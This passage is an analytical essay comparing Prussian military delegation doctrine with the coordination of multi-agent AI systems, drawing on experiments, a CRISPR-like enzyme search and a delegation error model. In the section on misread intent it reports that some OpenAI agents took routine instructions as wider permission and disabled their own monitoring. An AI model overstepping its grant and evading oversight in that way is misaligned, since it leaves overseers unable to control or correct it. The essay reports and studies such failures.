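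Designers can also build in a delay. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish before continuing. It could not redirect a subagent mid-task, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other. However fast the network was, a correction could arrive only after the work was done. Spohn told officers to write every order as if the messenger with a correction would never get through, and that advice applied literally to this system. The engineers expected later versions to let agents work and report at different times, although this makes it harder to keep their results consistent. More messages are not always better, because some of their early agents distracted each other with constant updates.

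Some agents may lose contact altogether. Nichols warns that a military unit whose agents depend on a distant data centre gives the enemy a link to cut. An agent running on a machine at the front can carry on without that link if the intent it was given still makes sense. For robots and ships, the Prussian army's old problem of losing contact could return almost unchanged.

For everyone else, quick messages make it tempting to interfere. Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of summaries of American officers' papers, includes two warnings about this from 2025. Captain Stephanie Albanese fears that AI will give every level of command the same picture at once and make leadership by mission seem hardly necessary. Major Salvatore Corrado describes senior commanders who watch live data and feel compelled to step in when a junior officer does something unexpected. The junior officers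 then get used to not deciding. Sigg found something similar in the German divisions of 1942 and 1943, whose captains had radios and seldom acted alone.

Both warnings concern human subordinates. William's order of 1858 was based on the same worry, that officers under constant correction never learn independence. An AI agent does not usually learn permanently from one job to the next, so a coordinator can overrule it repeatedly without making it a worse subordinate in later jobs, unless developers use records of such work to train the next model. Without such training, William's best argument against interference has little force, and the case for leaving agents alone has to be that it helps get the present task done.

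### Unpredictable tasks

A coordinator can't keep up with a task when events that would alter the plan come more often than it can issue new plans. Suppose 20 agents are rewriting parts of the same program, and every two minutes one of them makes a change that affects another's work. If the coordinator takes ten minutes to read the reports and reissue the tasks, each new plan is already five changes out of date. The agents then have to adjust to each other directly, or the coordinator has to divide the program so that their changes rarely affect each other's work.

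In the financial tasks, by contrast, a company's old filings don't change while an agent reads them. A division of labour made at the start can therefore last to the end, much as Moltke's railway timetables held until his armies met the enemy. In the web-browsing tasks, agents discover useful things as they work. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on these tasks, at 35 per cent against 32, while teams with a coordinator did no better. This fits the Prussian lesson that neighbours should stay in touch, but a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence for it.

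Minecraft shows that unpredictability can also be a reason to use a single agent with no subordinates. Nothing in the game changes while the agent thinks, but the right next step depends on the result of the last one. A single agent sees that result and adjusts at once. In a team, one agent has to report it and another has to read the report. Moltke needed subordinates because he couldn't fight at Nachod and march to Gitschin himself.

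The enzyme search was uncertain in another way, because nobody knew in advance what would be worth finding. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), one agent spotted the repeated stretches of DNA by eye. They resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agent had a reason to report them because its order was to look for unusual systems. It might have passed over them if it had been told in detail to record five named features of each protein.

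Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". That describes what people told the system, which may differ from what each of the 950 agents was told. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, disputes the claim. His colleagues there had shared what he calls essentially the same finding with Claude before they published it. He does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the agents had less freedom than the announcement implies, and the search is weaker evidence for leaving such agents to themselves.

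Of the pressures on the Prussian army, unpredictability still applies best to groups of AI agents. In 1866 it made orders go out of date for reasons unrelated to horses or rifles, and a coordinator that plans from old reports has the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish stable conditions, which suit fixed hierarchical checks, from uncertain ones, which suit more adaptive coordination.

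### Firepower and court politics

Deadlier firearms changed infantry command by breaking up the formations that an officer could direct with his voice. AI agents have no such formations. Firearms also killed officers, leaving sergeants and privates to take over. A lead agent's crash is easier to remedy. Anthropic's engineers save the state of a run at regular checkpoints, so they can resume it from where it failed without a subagent having to take command.

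Agents that run the same model share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and Nichols points out that they can therefore fail together. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy, whereas one soldier's poor performance does not spread to a thousand others. A shell landing in a column could also harm many soldiers at once, but infantry could protect itself by spreading out. Giving each agent more freedom does not offer the same protection, because every copy has the flaw wherever it runs.

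Using different models might protect a group of agents against a rare flaw they would otherwise share, but it can also make the group perform worse. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web browsing. For those with a coordinator, the task completion rate averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than for teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The experiment measured ordinary success and not protection against rare shared flaws, so it doesn't settle whether that protection would justify the lower completion rate.

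Court politics has even less of a counterpart among AI agents. Moltke gave princes his reasons partly because he could not count on their obedience. A coordinating agent does not have to respect anyone's birth, and it can replace a subagent that does poor work. The more common problem is that agents obey too readily. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking. They worry that this zone is wide in today's AI agents, which may be reluctant to challenge a bad request. The Prussian general who told an officer that he ought to know when to disobey was making a similar complaint.

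Politics may return if agents from different owners have to work together. Each would serve its own user or company, so a coordinator could no longer assume that they were all working toward the same result. Their position would be closer to that of Albert of Saxony in 1870, an ally with his own kingdom to consider, than to that of a Prussian general.

### Misread intent

In the delegation model, a superior should leave a decision to his subordinate when b² + v is less than s × T. The difference in aims, b, might come from ambition in a prince, but in an AI agent it can come from a misunderstanding, or from training that rewarded something slightly different from what the developers intended. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*,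 2026). More freedom would only have made this worse, as it would have with Steinmetz, who had plenty of initiative but used it wrongly.

Long chains of delegation can enlarge b. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A instructs B and B instructs C, and each passes on a slight misreading without questioning it. As a rough estimate from the model, if three agents in a row each misread the intent by a distance b and their errors point in random directions, the expected squared error is 3b². If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 3b and the squared error is 9b². Copies of one AI model are more likely than unrelated officers to err in the same direction. Passing the original purpose down unchanged, alongside each agent's own task, would help keep the errors from building up.

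Agents have an advantage over Alvensleben at Vionville because they can usually ask. The German rule required an officer to consult his superior first if he could. Under that rule, most AI agents should seldom depart from an instruction without asking. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is ambiguous and to check with the delegator or a person.

But 950 agents could easily ask the coordinator more questions than it can answer. A sensible compromise is to require agents to ask before taking actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending money, and to let them use their judgement on work that a later check can correct, such as a draft.

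### A coordinator that can be copied

A more radical argument holds that AI organisations will not need to delegate at all. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, notes that Sundar Pichai of Google cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of him could run as many copies of itself as the company had computers for. These copies could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every software change and answer every customer, with the whole company following one vision.

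Patel adds that such a firm would have no employees pursuing aims of their own. A central model would absorb whatever its copies learned, and the models could avoid the misunderstandings of ordinary language by exchanging their internal representations directly. He is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he gives himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work.

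His point about attention is sound. In the model's example, a general with twelve units needs half an hour for each, so the last unit waits six hours for his decision. With twelve copies of the general, no unit waits for another. To show what else changes, the next comparison keeps s at 1 and divides the subordinate's error of 4 into 3 for his different aims (b²) and 1 for not knowing what his neighbours are doing (v). It also includes the half hour that subordinates need to decide, which the simpler version left out. The table gives the expected squared error for each unit.

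| Who decides | Messages take two hours | Messages are instant |
|---|---|---|
| One general for all twelve units (average) | 5.25 | 3.25 |
| A subordinate with each unit, with aims of his own | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Twelve copies of the general at headquarters | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| One copy of the general with each unit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Copies of the general do better than either the general alone or ordinary subordinates. While messages are slow, a copy does best beside its unit, where it can act on what it sees. This is delegation to a subordinate who shares his superior's aims exactly. When messages are instant, the copy's location makes no difference, and it hardly matters whether it is called a coordinator or a subordinate.

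Neither arrangement removes the error of 1 for neighbours, because each copy decides without knowing what the other eleven have just decided, even though all twelve want the same thing. With these numbers, consulting each other first is worthwhile only if it takes less than an hour. After that, the change in the situation outweighs the gain from consulting. Copying solves the general's shortage of attention but not the problem of coordination. Someone still has to decide the one thing that the copies must do together, as Moltke did on the night before Königgrätz.

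It is also doubtful that b would be zero. A copy has the coordinator's training, but it can identify the purpose of a job only if it also has the coordinator's notes and messages. If it receives all of them, they fill its context window before it starts work. If it receives a summary, the summary may be too short, which caused trouble for Anthropic's subagents. Patel's merged models might avoid this problem by sharing more than text. But he suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep messages in discrete tokens, because having to compress a thought makes it more useful to others.

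The copies would also make the same mistakes. In the model, v stands for random errors that average out over many units. A misjudgement built into the weights would bias every copy in the same direction, and a copy checking another's work might well miss it. Such checks can still help. Kim and colleagues found that agents of the same model family made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average when they checked each other or a coordinator checked them. But Kameke, Alvensleben and Steinmetz all mistook a strong French force for a weak one, and an army led entirely by copies of any one of them would have made that mistake everywhere.

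Copies also cost money, which may be better spent on something else. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, teams with a weaker coordinator and strong subagents did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weaker subagents, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a team with a weak coordinator and strong subagents completed 42 per cent of the tasks, compared with 32 per cent for a team in which every agent was strong. The tests covered only small teams of models that are now old, on one kind of task, but they suggest that a firm with spare computing power should first use it for better subagents.
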